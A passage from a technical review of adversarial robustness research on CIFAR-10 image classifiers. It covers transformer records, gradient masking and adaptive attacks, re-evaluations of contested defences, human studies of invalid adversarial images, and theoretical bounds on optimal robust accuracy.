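| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 1 million | 62.83% | 65.71% | 2.88 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

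The gain shrinks as the network grows, and shrinks further with more data. In the last row it is 38 test images, few enough that variation between training runs could account for some of them. The same redesign gained 1.39 points under a 20-step PGD attack, so most of the apparent improvement disappeared under the stronger test.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch using a weighted mixture of all the patches, with weights that depend on the patches' content, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring positions. A transformer therefore starts with fewer assumptions about images and usually needs more data to do well. The best transformer on RobustBench, from 2022, has a robust accuracy of only 57.58%.

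In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to overfitting. They trained transformers on the 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had used for their WideResNet in 2023. Their networks split each CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. They kept the TRADES loss with ten attack steps but lowered the penalty weight from 5 to 3 and switched to the Lion optimiser.

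All the networks below trained on the same number of synthetic images. An epoch is a fixed amount of training, so training for more epochs repeats the images more often.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
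| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

At 2,000 epochs, the larger transformer is 1.48 points more robust than the ordinary WideResNet. Training the transformer five times as long adds another 2.80 points, bringing its robust accuracy to 74.97%, which is 1.26 points above the 73.71% record. Its standard accuracy is also 2.08 points higher.

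The record network also trained for 10,000 epochs, according to Wu and colleagues, and it had more parameters, six times as many synthetic images and better image generators. The transformer still outperformed it. Wu and colleagues expect that training on the record network's images would improve the transformer further, but those images were not public when they submitted their paper.

The new optimiser does not explain the result by itself. When Wu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with Lion, its robust accuracy was 67.42%, compared with 67.31% for the original. Synthetic data, however, is essential. Under a 40-step PGD attack, a ViT-B/2 trained only on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 56.85%, while one trained on a mixture containing 90% synthetic images had 73.77%. This gain of about 17 points is far larger than the gain from changing the architecture.

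Nobody appears to have confirmed the 74.97% independently. RobustBench did not list the network in April 2026, and Wu and colleagues report results against AutoAttack but not against an attack designed for their network. Their main results table gives the figure as 74.94%, a difference of three images.

The claim is still worth taking seriously because the network has no random components and no operation that would hide its gradients from an attack. RobustBench lists eleven adversarially trained networks whose accuracy fell further when another attack followed AutoAttack, and the largest additional drop was 0.13 points. A similar drop would leave the transformer well above the record.

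### Why hidden gradients make a defence look strong

AutoAttack is less reliable for defences that interfere with gradients. Suppose a network scores the correct class 3 points above its nearest rival, and this lead falls steadily to −1 as an attacker alters the image. A gradient attack can follow this slope until the network makes a mistake. If the defender rounds the lead to the nearest whole number, the altered image still fools the network, because its lead is still −1. But the rounded lead has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow.

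Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer points towards them. Measured robust accuracy rises while true robust accuracy stays the same. Masking can also occur by accident when a defender adds a component for another reason.

Noise has a similar effect. If a defence adds random noise to each image, the gradient changes every time the attacker calculates it. A step that helps under one draw of noise may hurt under the next. The usual answer is to average the gradient over many draws:

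$$\bar g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(x+\delta;\,r_j),\,y\big)$$

Here $r_j$ is one draw of the defence's random values, and $m$ is the number of draws. This method, expectation over transformation, finds changes that raise the loss on average across draws rather than for a single draw.

To get around a flat operation, an attacker can run the defence unchanged to get its output but replace the flat operation with a smooth one when calculating the gradient. In the rounding example, the attacker calculates the gradient as if the rounding were not there. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means building a copy of the network without the flat operation, attacking the copy, and using the resulting image against the full defence.

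Adaptive evaluation means choosing among such techniques to suit the defence being tested. It can matter even for a simple design, such as the defences studied in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which pick one of several networks at random for each image. In that paper's ImageNet examples, a standard gradient attack with a budget of 4/255 fooled neither network in a pair, but an attack adapted to the ensemble fooled both within the same budget.

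### MeanSparse and the stable neural ODE

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added a filter to networks that had already gone through adversarial training. They argue that small variations of a feature around its average tell the network little about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. Their filter removes these variations just before each activation function:

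$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{in}}$ is the value of a feature, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the training images. If $\mu$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, a value of 0.1 becomes 0, while a value of 0.3 is unchanged. Calculating these statistics takes one pass through the training set, and the method does not change the network's weights.

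The filter is flat around the mean, where feature values are most common, so it blocks gradients there. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, and they added the filter after training partly because the missing gradients would otherwise interfere with learning.

They checked the improvement in two ways on a ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the original network had 57.37% accuracy and the filtered one had 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changing the features the filter would block. Under that attack the filtered network had 53.56% accuracy, still two points above the original. They concluded that most of the improvement was real.

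Neither check is conclusive. Square Attack is much weaker on this network than gradient attacks, one of which left the original at 49.12% accuracy. The adaptive attack avoids the blocked features, but its gradients still cannot pass through them. BPDA restores those gradients, and RobustBench records the result of using it against two much larger networks with the filter.

The leaderboard also includes a defence from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). It adds a block that treats a network's features as the starting point of a differential equation, $dz/dt=g(z)$, and uses the state $z$ at a later time to classify the image. An equilibrium is a point where $g(z)=0$, so a state there does not change. If the equilibrium is stable, states that start nearby stay near it, and under a stronger form of stability they return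 to it. This is meant to make an attacker's small disturbance fade as the equation runs. But drawing states together can also shrink the gradient, which may make the defence harder to attack directly without making it more robust.

For the neural ODE, the stronger evaluation added a transfer attack from the underlying WideResNet. The table gives robust accuracy for each defence and for the network it was built on.

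| Defence | Network alone | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, the defence seemed to improve the network under AutoAttack, but the defended network's best known accuracy is lower than that of the network alone. MeanSparse also adds little robustness to a network without adversarial training. At 8/255, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.0% before Amini and colleagues added the filter and at most 0.01% afterwards.

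### Defences that use diffusion models

Diffusion models supply most of the synthetic images for adversarial training, but they can also be used to clean images before classification. Nie and colleagues proposed one such method, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It first adds random noise to the incoming image to obscure the attacker's changes. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and a classifier labels the cleaned image. The classifier needs no adversarial training.

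Too much noise destroys the picture as well as the attack, so the amount is a compromise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 to one pixel value is only an eighth as large as the typical noise. But an attacker can coordinate changes across all 3,072 values, and the whole pattern can have a length of 1.74, which is seven times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Noise of this size therefore does not erase the attack, and the defence depends on how the diffusion model treats what remains.

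Purification is difficult to test. The process is random, so an attacker has to average over many runs. Each run has many denoising steps, and backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of memory and computation. A tester who takes shortcuts can easily overestimate the defence's robustness. Lee and Kim made this criticism in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), arguing that attacks developed for adversarially trained networks may not be the strongest against purification.

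Chen and colleagues removed the separate classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). Their method uses a diffusion model that can denoise an image on the assumption that it belongs to a given class. If the image shows a ship, the model should remove noise more accurately when told "ship" than when told "frog". In simplified form, the classifier chooses

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2\Big],$$

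where $x_t$ is the image with noise $\varepsilon$ added at level $t$, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of that noise for class $y$, and $w_t$ is a weight. The denoising error approximates how improbable the image is for each class, so the rule picks the class that best explains the image. This takes many noisy copies of the image for each of the ten classes, which makes both classification and attack expensive.

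RobustBench excludes random and optimisation-based classifiers, so its leaderboard lists none of these defences. Their published scores have not had the check that the leaderboard's entries received.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) describes a purification method that does not use a diffusion model. It rebuilds the image from a tensor network, a compressed representation made of small connected arrays. On CIFAR-10, the method scored an average of 0.36 points higher than the second-best method in the paper's comparison. The test was AutoAttack, which provides weaker evidence for a purification method than for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

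### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the highest claim, in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They took inspiration from human vision, in which the eye moves constantly and sees objects at different levels of sharpness. Their network receives four versions of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast.

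Fort and Lakshminarayanan also use the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, earlier layers often still classify it as a dog. They attach a simple classifier to each layer and combine the answers with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all that class's scores. It then takes the median score for each class across layers, or another middle-ranking value.

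Suppose an attacker has fooled only layer C of three:

| Layer | Dog score | Car score | Dog after subtraction | Car after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |

Averaging the original scores gives 2.7 for dog and 5.7 for car, so layer C determines the answer. After the subtractions, the medians are 0 for dog and −1 for car, so the ensemble correctly classifies the image as a dog.

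The example also shows how CrossMax can mask gradients. Small changes to the scores of layers B and C do not affect the result, so an attacker cannot use the gradient to find out how to fool those layers. The attacker would need to change the scores of several layers together, but the gradient reflects only one layer.

Under a version of AutoAttack for random defences, a combination of three such ensembles had a robust accuracy of 71.88% without adversarial training and 78.13% with light adversarial training. Both figures come from only 128 test images. The second has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the sample could not clearly separate this defence from the 73.71% record even if the attack had been strong enough.

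Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking was very unlikely. They also found that attacks on their network produced recognisable changes, and that an unlimited attack towards a class could create an image of that class from scratch. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise. They proposed that a network whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

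In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this with the publicly released code. They first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. It found one only 60% of the time, so it could miss many adversarial examples.

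They then built a stronger attack in stages, using 100 test images. In the third to fifth rows, each attack adds a technique to the one in the row above.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% |
| More averaging, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% |
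| Best result from this attack and a second one | 10.9% |

Removing CrossMax from the attacked copy produced the largest single drop, strong evidence that CrossMax had been hiding gradients. All these techniques already existed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues also point out that although robust networks often have recognisable gradients, a network can have them without being robust. Another defence, ME-Net, had already shown this.

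The first version of their own attack contained a serious error. It ran in rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the total change to an image could grow to 160/255 after 20 rounds. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures above come from their corrected version. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

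Fort also defended the method. With a stronger network and a correctly limited attack, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.6% for the public network in the corrected re-evaluation. He argued that some successful attacks had changed what people saw in the image, so they should not count simply as failures of the classifier. His note includes no new figure for CIFAR-10.

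Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues could not test the networks behind the 71.88% and 78.13% claims because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Those networks, particularly the adversarially trained one, might be more robust than the public network. But the adversarially trained network scored only 46.88% before Fort and Lakshminarayanan added the ensembles. The other 31 points came from combining predictions, the part of the defence that the re-evaluation found misleading. The 78.13% is therefore not credible evidence that anyone has come close to 80%.

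### How much has come from methods other than scale

Changes in method have greatly improved robust accuracy on a fixed network and dataset. The best WideResNet-34-10 on RobustBench trained without extra images dates from 2022 and has a robust accuracy of 58.04%. That is 14 points more than Mądry and colleagues' original, although TRADES had already achieved nine of those points by 2019.

Once networks have tens of millions of synthetic images, changing the architecture or defence gains much less. A 2024 network that uses the modified TRADES penalty from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* has a robust accuracy of 67.73%, 0.42 points above Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, which also used 20 million synthetic images. The redesigned WideResNet gained 0.38 points at 50 million images, and the larger transformer gained 1.48. By comparison, adding 50 million synthetic images to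 the training data of a WideResNet-70-16 raised its robust accuracy by more than 13 points.

The transformer is the strongest evidence that the choice of method still limits the record. Of the three claims above 73.71%, only the transformer's 74.97% still looks likely to be right, though it needs independent confirmation. Even if it is confirmed, a network would have to classify another 503 test images correctly under attack to reach 80%. Another change of architecture that added as much as the move from WideResNets to transformers would close less than a third of that gap.

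## How people perform, and images that no longer fit their label

RobustBench scores answers against the original labels, even when an altered image no longer shows its labelled class. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that this happens often enough to make a perfect score unattainable. Their evidence is a small experiment in which people tried to classify the images that had fooled the record-holding network.

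### The 2024 human study

AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues saved the original and altered versions of each. Three members of their research group each labelled all 5,258 images, starting with the altered ones. They worked in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, also labelled the altered images, using similar instructions.

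On average, the three people scored about 25 percentage points lower on the altered images than on the originals, and each lost at least 21 points. Changes within the benchmark's budget can therefore mislead people even when they aren't rushed.

To get a figure comparable with the leaderboard, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 altered images that the network had labelled correctly. They then added the average number that the raters got right among the other 2,629. That average works out at about 1,675 images, or 64%, so the estimate of human accuracy is

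$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}\approx 90.46\%.$$

This figure averages only the three people. GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 images, or 44.12%, which gives it 85.31% under the same assumption.

The raters also made mistakes on the original images. If they scored 64% on the altered versions and about 25 points higher on the originals, they got about 89% of the originals right. The average rater missed 954 of the 2,629 altered images and would probably have missed about 300 without any attack. These images are harder than most of CIFAR-10, since they include the 632 that the record network gets wrong even unaltered.

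The same calculation gives a rough figure for human accuracy on the whole unaltered test set. If people labelled all of the other 7,371 originals correctly, they would score about 97%, and the attack would have lowered their accuracy by between six and seven points, compared with 20 for the network. But 97% is an upper estimate, because the raters never saw those originals and would surely have got some wrong.

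### The 727 invalid images

An altered image is invalid if people can no longer recognise its labelled class. Because people sometimes guess right, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 images are valid and 727 are invalid.

Bartoldson and colleagues call about 39% of the invalid images (roughly 280) deceptive, meaning that most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. In their published examples, the attack added features of birds, deer or dogs. The other invalid images are ambiguous, with no class clearly visible. One comment after the study was that the attack had made pictures confusing, for instance by blurring part of the object into the background.

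Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the record network's score to

$$\frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273}\approx 79.49\%.$$

The human estimate rises to 96.46% on the same 9,273 images.

Invalid images make up 27.65% of the network's failures, so most of its errors under attack have another cause. At least one person could recognise the labelled class in nearly all of the other 1,902 images, and the network still got them wrong. The 629 extra images that a network needs for 80% are only a third of those 1,902. **Invalid images may rule out a perfect score for a classifier that sees as people do, but they do not explain why classifiers remain below 80%.**

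### How reliable the estimates are

The 90.46% is an upper estimate of human robustness. The attack targeted the network, and changes chosen to fool people could only cause more human errors. The assumption about the 7,371 images that nobody checked also raises the estimate.

That assumption guarantees anyone a high score. A person who guessed at random would get about 263 of the 2,629 images right and receive credit for the other 7,371, for a total of 76.3%. That is higher than the record network's score, so the study could hardly have found that people do worse than the network. GPT-4's 85.31% has the same problem, and Bartoldson and colleagues warn that it does not mean GPT-4 is more robust, because nobody attacked GPT-4. They also note that the human score of 90.46% is close to the limit predicted by their scaling laws. The agreement is weak support for either number, because so much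 of the human score is assumed.

Three raters from one research group are a small and unusual sample. They already knew CIFAR-10, which probably helped them recognise such small pictures, but fatigue may have made them less accurate. They also labelled the altered images before the originals. If seeing the altered version made the original easier to recognise, the 25-point drop is somewhat too large.

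The count of 727 depends on the number of raters. Suppose an image contains no information about its class and every rater guesses with low confidence. With four raters, the chance that at least two guess correctly is about 5%, so the rule would almost always mark the image invalid. With 20 raters, the chance rises to about 61%, so a larger study would need a different rule, such as a minimum share of correct answers.

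Some of the 727 "invalid" images may still show something of their original class. The two human estimates, 90.46% and 96.46%, imply that each person correctly labelled about 100 of them. The rule allows at most one correct rater per invalid image, so the three people must have been right on different images. One person therefore gave the original label, with low confidence, on about 300 images, or 42% of the 727. Random guessing would produce this on only about a quarter of the 727. The raters may have seen a trace of the right class, or they may have improved their odds by ruling out unlikely classes.

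Other images may have been too blurred to identify even before the attack. The rule uses only people's answers on the altered versions, so it can wrongly count these images as ones the attack made unrecognisable.

A more serious problem with the revised score of 79.49% is that Bartoldson and colleagues screened only the images that their record network got wrong. Every image they removed was therefore one of its errors, and removing them can only raise its score. A fair test would also screen the 7,371 images it got right. If 500 of those were invalid, the score would fall to 6,871 out of 8,773, or 78.3%. Other networks fail on different images, so comparing networks on the remaining 9,273 images also favours this one. A score of 79.49% on this test therefore doesn't mean that the network is close to 80% on the leaderboard.

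Nobody appears to have published a replication, although Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in a public online quiz. Larger studies have measured other things. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) recruited 330 people online and asked whether they could tell that an image had been perturbed, at sizes from 1/255 to 8/255. A person can notice noise on a picture of a horse and still recognise the horse, so this doesn't measure whether the perturbation fools people.

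### Whether invalid images limit every classifier

If 727 test images can become invalid within the budget, a classifier that always agreed with people could score at most 92.73% on the ordinary benchmark. A classifier that kept giving the original label despite the visible change could score higher, because the benchmark would count that label as correct even though people consider it wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that such classifiers exist. They distinguished excessive sensitivity, where a classifier's answer changes although the picture's meaning has not, from excessive invariance, where the answer stays the same although the meaning has changed. Ordinary adversarial attacks test only for excessive sensitivity.

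To find excessive invariance, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST so that people would read them as different digits. For each of 100 test images, they searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They changed the test image to look as much like that digit as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor.

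Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| L-infinity budget | Method | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

People did not relabel any of the unaltered digits, so the changes caused the disagreement. Robust networks mostly did not switch to the new label when people did. On the digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network trained for that budget with Mądry and colleagues' method never did.

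Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified defence, proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about chance. The proof is correct, but it guarantees some labels that people reject.

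The 92.73% figure is therefore not a mathematical ceiling on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also found that no two images they compared from different classes are close enough for an attacker to turn them into the same picture, so nothing in the test set forces a classifier to fail on an invalid image. A real ceiling would have to come from the whole distribution of images, where a picture that looks like a dog usually is a dog. A classifier that learned from this distribution would have good reason to answer "dog".

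The MNIST experiments used much larger changes than the CIFAR-10 benchmark allows. A budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the benchmark's 8/255, so the rates at which people changed their labels do not carry over to CIFAR-10. The earlier CIFAR-10 results that Tramèr and colleagues cite also used larger changes. Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled human labellers at 25/255, and Tsipras and colleagues gradually turned images of one class into another at 32/255. The claim that 8/255 is enough to make hundreds of test images no longer fit their label rests mainly on the 2024 study.

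Bartoldson and colleagues want researchers to design attacks that produce only valid images. Such an attack needs a way to tell whether a picture still shows its class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that can do this is as hard as solving the classification problem. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

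Existing measures are far from this ideal. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study, found that none of the pixel norms fits human perception of small image changes. Nor did the alternatives it tested, including structural similarity and distances calculated by a deep network. A smaller budget would produce fewer invalid images but would also make the valid ones easier to classify. For now, the most direct remedy is for people to inspect the images.

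Invalid images can also appear during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show one case where the ten-step PGD attack used in adversarial training changed a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The network is then trained to label this image a horse. Raghunathan and colleagues assumed that this does not happen when they explained why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Nobody has measured how common such images are in training, so their effect on the record network is unknown.

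### How easily small changes fool people

Earlier experiments help show whether the 2024 result is plausible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They used a budget of 32/255, four times the CIFAR-10 limit. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

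People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on unaltered ones. To check whether any noise of this size would have the same effect, Elsayed and colleagues also added the perturbation upside down. Most people did better with the flipped perturbation than with the original attack. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for a picture of an airplane. They chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance would predict.

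With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues therefore concluded that they had fooled hurried viewers without changing what the pictures showed. They recognised that this reasoning would fail if an attack also worked on unhurried people. The correct labels come from human judgement, so if most people who look carefully at an altered picture see a dog, we have little basis for still calling it a horse.

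An average of individual scores, such as the 90.46% in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, combines two kinds of mistake. If one rater misses an image that the others recognise, that person has made an error, but if everyone misses it, the label itself is in doubt.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people made more errors on attacked images (13.5%) than on images with a flipped perturbation (8.9%), even when they had as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs. The perturbations were large enough that they may simply have hidden important parts of the picture.

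Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat, even if neither looked much like one. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the version that networks also rated as more cat-like a few percentage points more often than expected by chance. The preference grew with the size of the change. People are therefore slightly sensitive to changes of about the benchmark's size, but this effect is far weaker than mistaking a horse for a dog.

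Other researchers doubt that people and networks have much in common in how they classify adversarial images. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between the two was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the answers people could choose from, agreement fell almost to chance.

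The kind of network under attack may explain why Bartoldson and colleagues found a much larger effect. An attack can fool an ordinary network by exploiting non-robust features that people do not notice, but to fool a robust network it has to alter the shapes and textures that people also use.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it, then asked 119 people to sort the altered photographs into nine classes. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds.

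Images altered to fool the ordinary network had little effect on people, but those altered to fool a robust version changed about 90% of human answers at an L2 budget of 30. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short display does not seem to explain the result.

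Their budget was larger than the one on CIFAR-10. The photographs had 150,528 pixel values, and changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2.$$

A budget of 30 is about two and a half times as long, so the 90% disruption is weak evidence of how often people would fail at 8/255. The contrast between ordinary and robust networks still supports the explanation of the 2024 result. It also implies that invalid images could make up a larger share of the remaining failures as classifiers improve.

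Gaziv and colleagues also designed altered images on one robust network and tested them on both people and a separately trained copy of that network. The perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as the copy. This is better evidence of a human advantage than the 90.46% estimate, because the images directly targeted neither the people nor the copy. However, it applies to one family of networks on large photographs, not to the CIFAR-10 record holder.

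Recordings from a monkey's brain suggest a smaller advantage, or none. For *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They built a network to predict each site's response, used it to design small changes to photographs, and showed the altered photographs to the monkey. Over six days, they repeatedly retrained the network on the new recordings so that its attacks became more effective.

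They measured how far an attack moved each site's response, relative to how much that response normally varied between photographs. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The sites could be even more sensitive than measured, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model of the brain, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients.

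A change of L2 length 10 to a picture that normally drew little or no response from a site could make the site respond to it more strongly than to its preferred kind of picture. But the brain combines signals from many sites, so an animal may still identify the object when a change disrupts one of them. Guo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that biological vision is immune to small perturbations, but they did not measure how often the monkey would have misidentified the pictures.

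### What "human-level" could mean

These studies suggest several possible targets, and how far the record network is from human level depends on which target applies. The table gives the human score for each.

| Meaning of human level | Human score | Record network on the same measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising unaltered images | At most about 97% | 93.68% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the record network | At most 90.46% | 73.71% |
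| The same, with the 727 invalid images removed | At most 96.46% | 79.49% |
| Agreeing with the raters on what altered images show | At most 92.73% on the ordinary benchmark | 73.71% |
| Withstanding attacks aimed at people themselves | Unknown, but no higher than 90.46% | 73.71% |

Researchers who speak of human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 usually mean the 90.46% figure, rounded to 90%. It is a reasonable target for a classifier that should recognise whatever people can still recognise in these images. To reach 90.46%, a network would have to classify 1,675 more images correctly than the record network does, over two and a half times the increase needed to reach 80%.

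The last row of the table is the closest human equivalent to robust accuracy and the hardest to measure. The twofold advantage that Gaziv and colleagues found suggests people would still beat at least some robust networks on such a test. But a better attack on people would lower their score, and nobody knows whether it would stay above 80%.

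## Estimates of the best possible robust accuracy

A score of 80% is possible only if some classifier could reach it, whatever its design or training. The highest robust accuracy that any classifier could have is the optimal robust accuracy:

$$A^*(\epsilon)=\sup_{f}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\big]$$

Here $f$ can be any function from images to labels, and $\mathcal D$ is the whole distribution from which CIFAR-10's images and labels come. A useful ceiling has to come from images that the classifier has not seen, because a network that Yang and colleagues trained on the 10,000 test images reached 99.99% robust accuracy. Sampling error is small with 10,000 test images, so a classifier whose true robust accuracy is 80% would typically score within about 0.4 points of that.

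### How a budget raises the unavoidable error

Suppose each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes. Inputs in the positive class follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and inputs in the negative class follow one with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The distributions overlap near zero, where an input could belong to either class.

Without an attacker, the best classifier labels everything above zero as positive. It mislabels a positive input only if that input falls more than two standard deviations below the mean of the positive class, which happens 2.3% of the time. This minimum error on unaltered inputs is called the Bayes error.

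If an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.25, any positive-class input below 0.25 can end up on the wrong side of zero, so the error rises to 6.7%. No other classifier can do better against this attacker. If the attacker moves every positive-class input down by 0.25 and every negative-class input up by 0.25, the two classes have means of 0.75 and −0.75, and the lowest possible error for those is also 6.7%. For any budget $\epsilon$ up to 1, the unavoidable error is $\Phi\big(-(1-\epsilon)/0.5\big)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $z$.

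| Budget | Unavoidable error | Optimal robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The same classifier is best at every budget, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict here, but the ceiling still falls as the budget grows. If the classes did not overlap and the gap between them were wider than twice the budget, the ceiling would be 100%. The ceiling for CIFAR-10 therefore depends on how much its classes overlap once an attacker has moved the images. Nobody knows the distribution the images come from, so researchers have to estimate this overlap from samples.

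### Matching images from different classes

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a way to calculate the unavoidable error for any two equally common classes. If a cat image and a horse image are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and the classifier will get one of them wrong whichever label it chooses.

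The calculation pairs every example of one class with an example of the other. A pair costs 0 if the two are within $2\epsilon$ of each other and 1 if they are not. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, gives the lowest average cost $C$. Bhagoji and his co-authors proved that

$$\text{unavoidable error}=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

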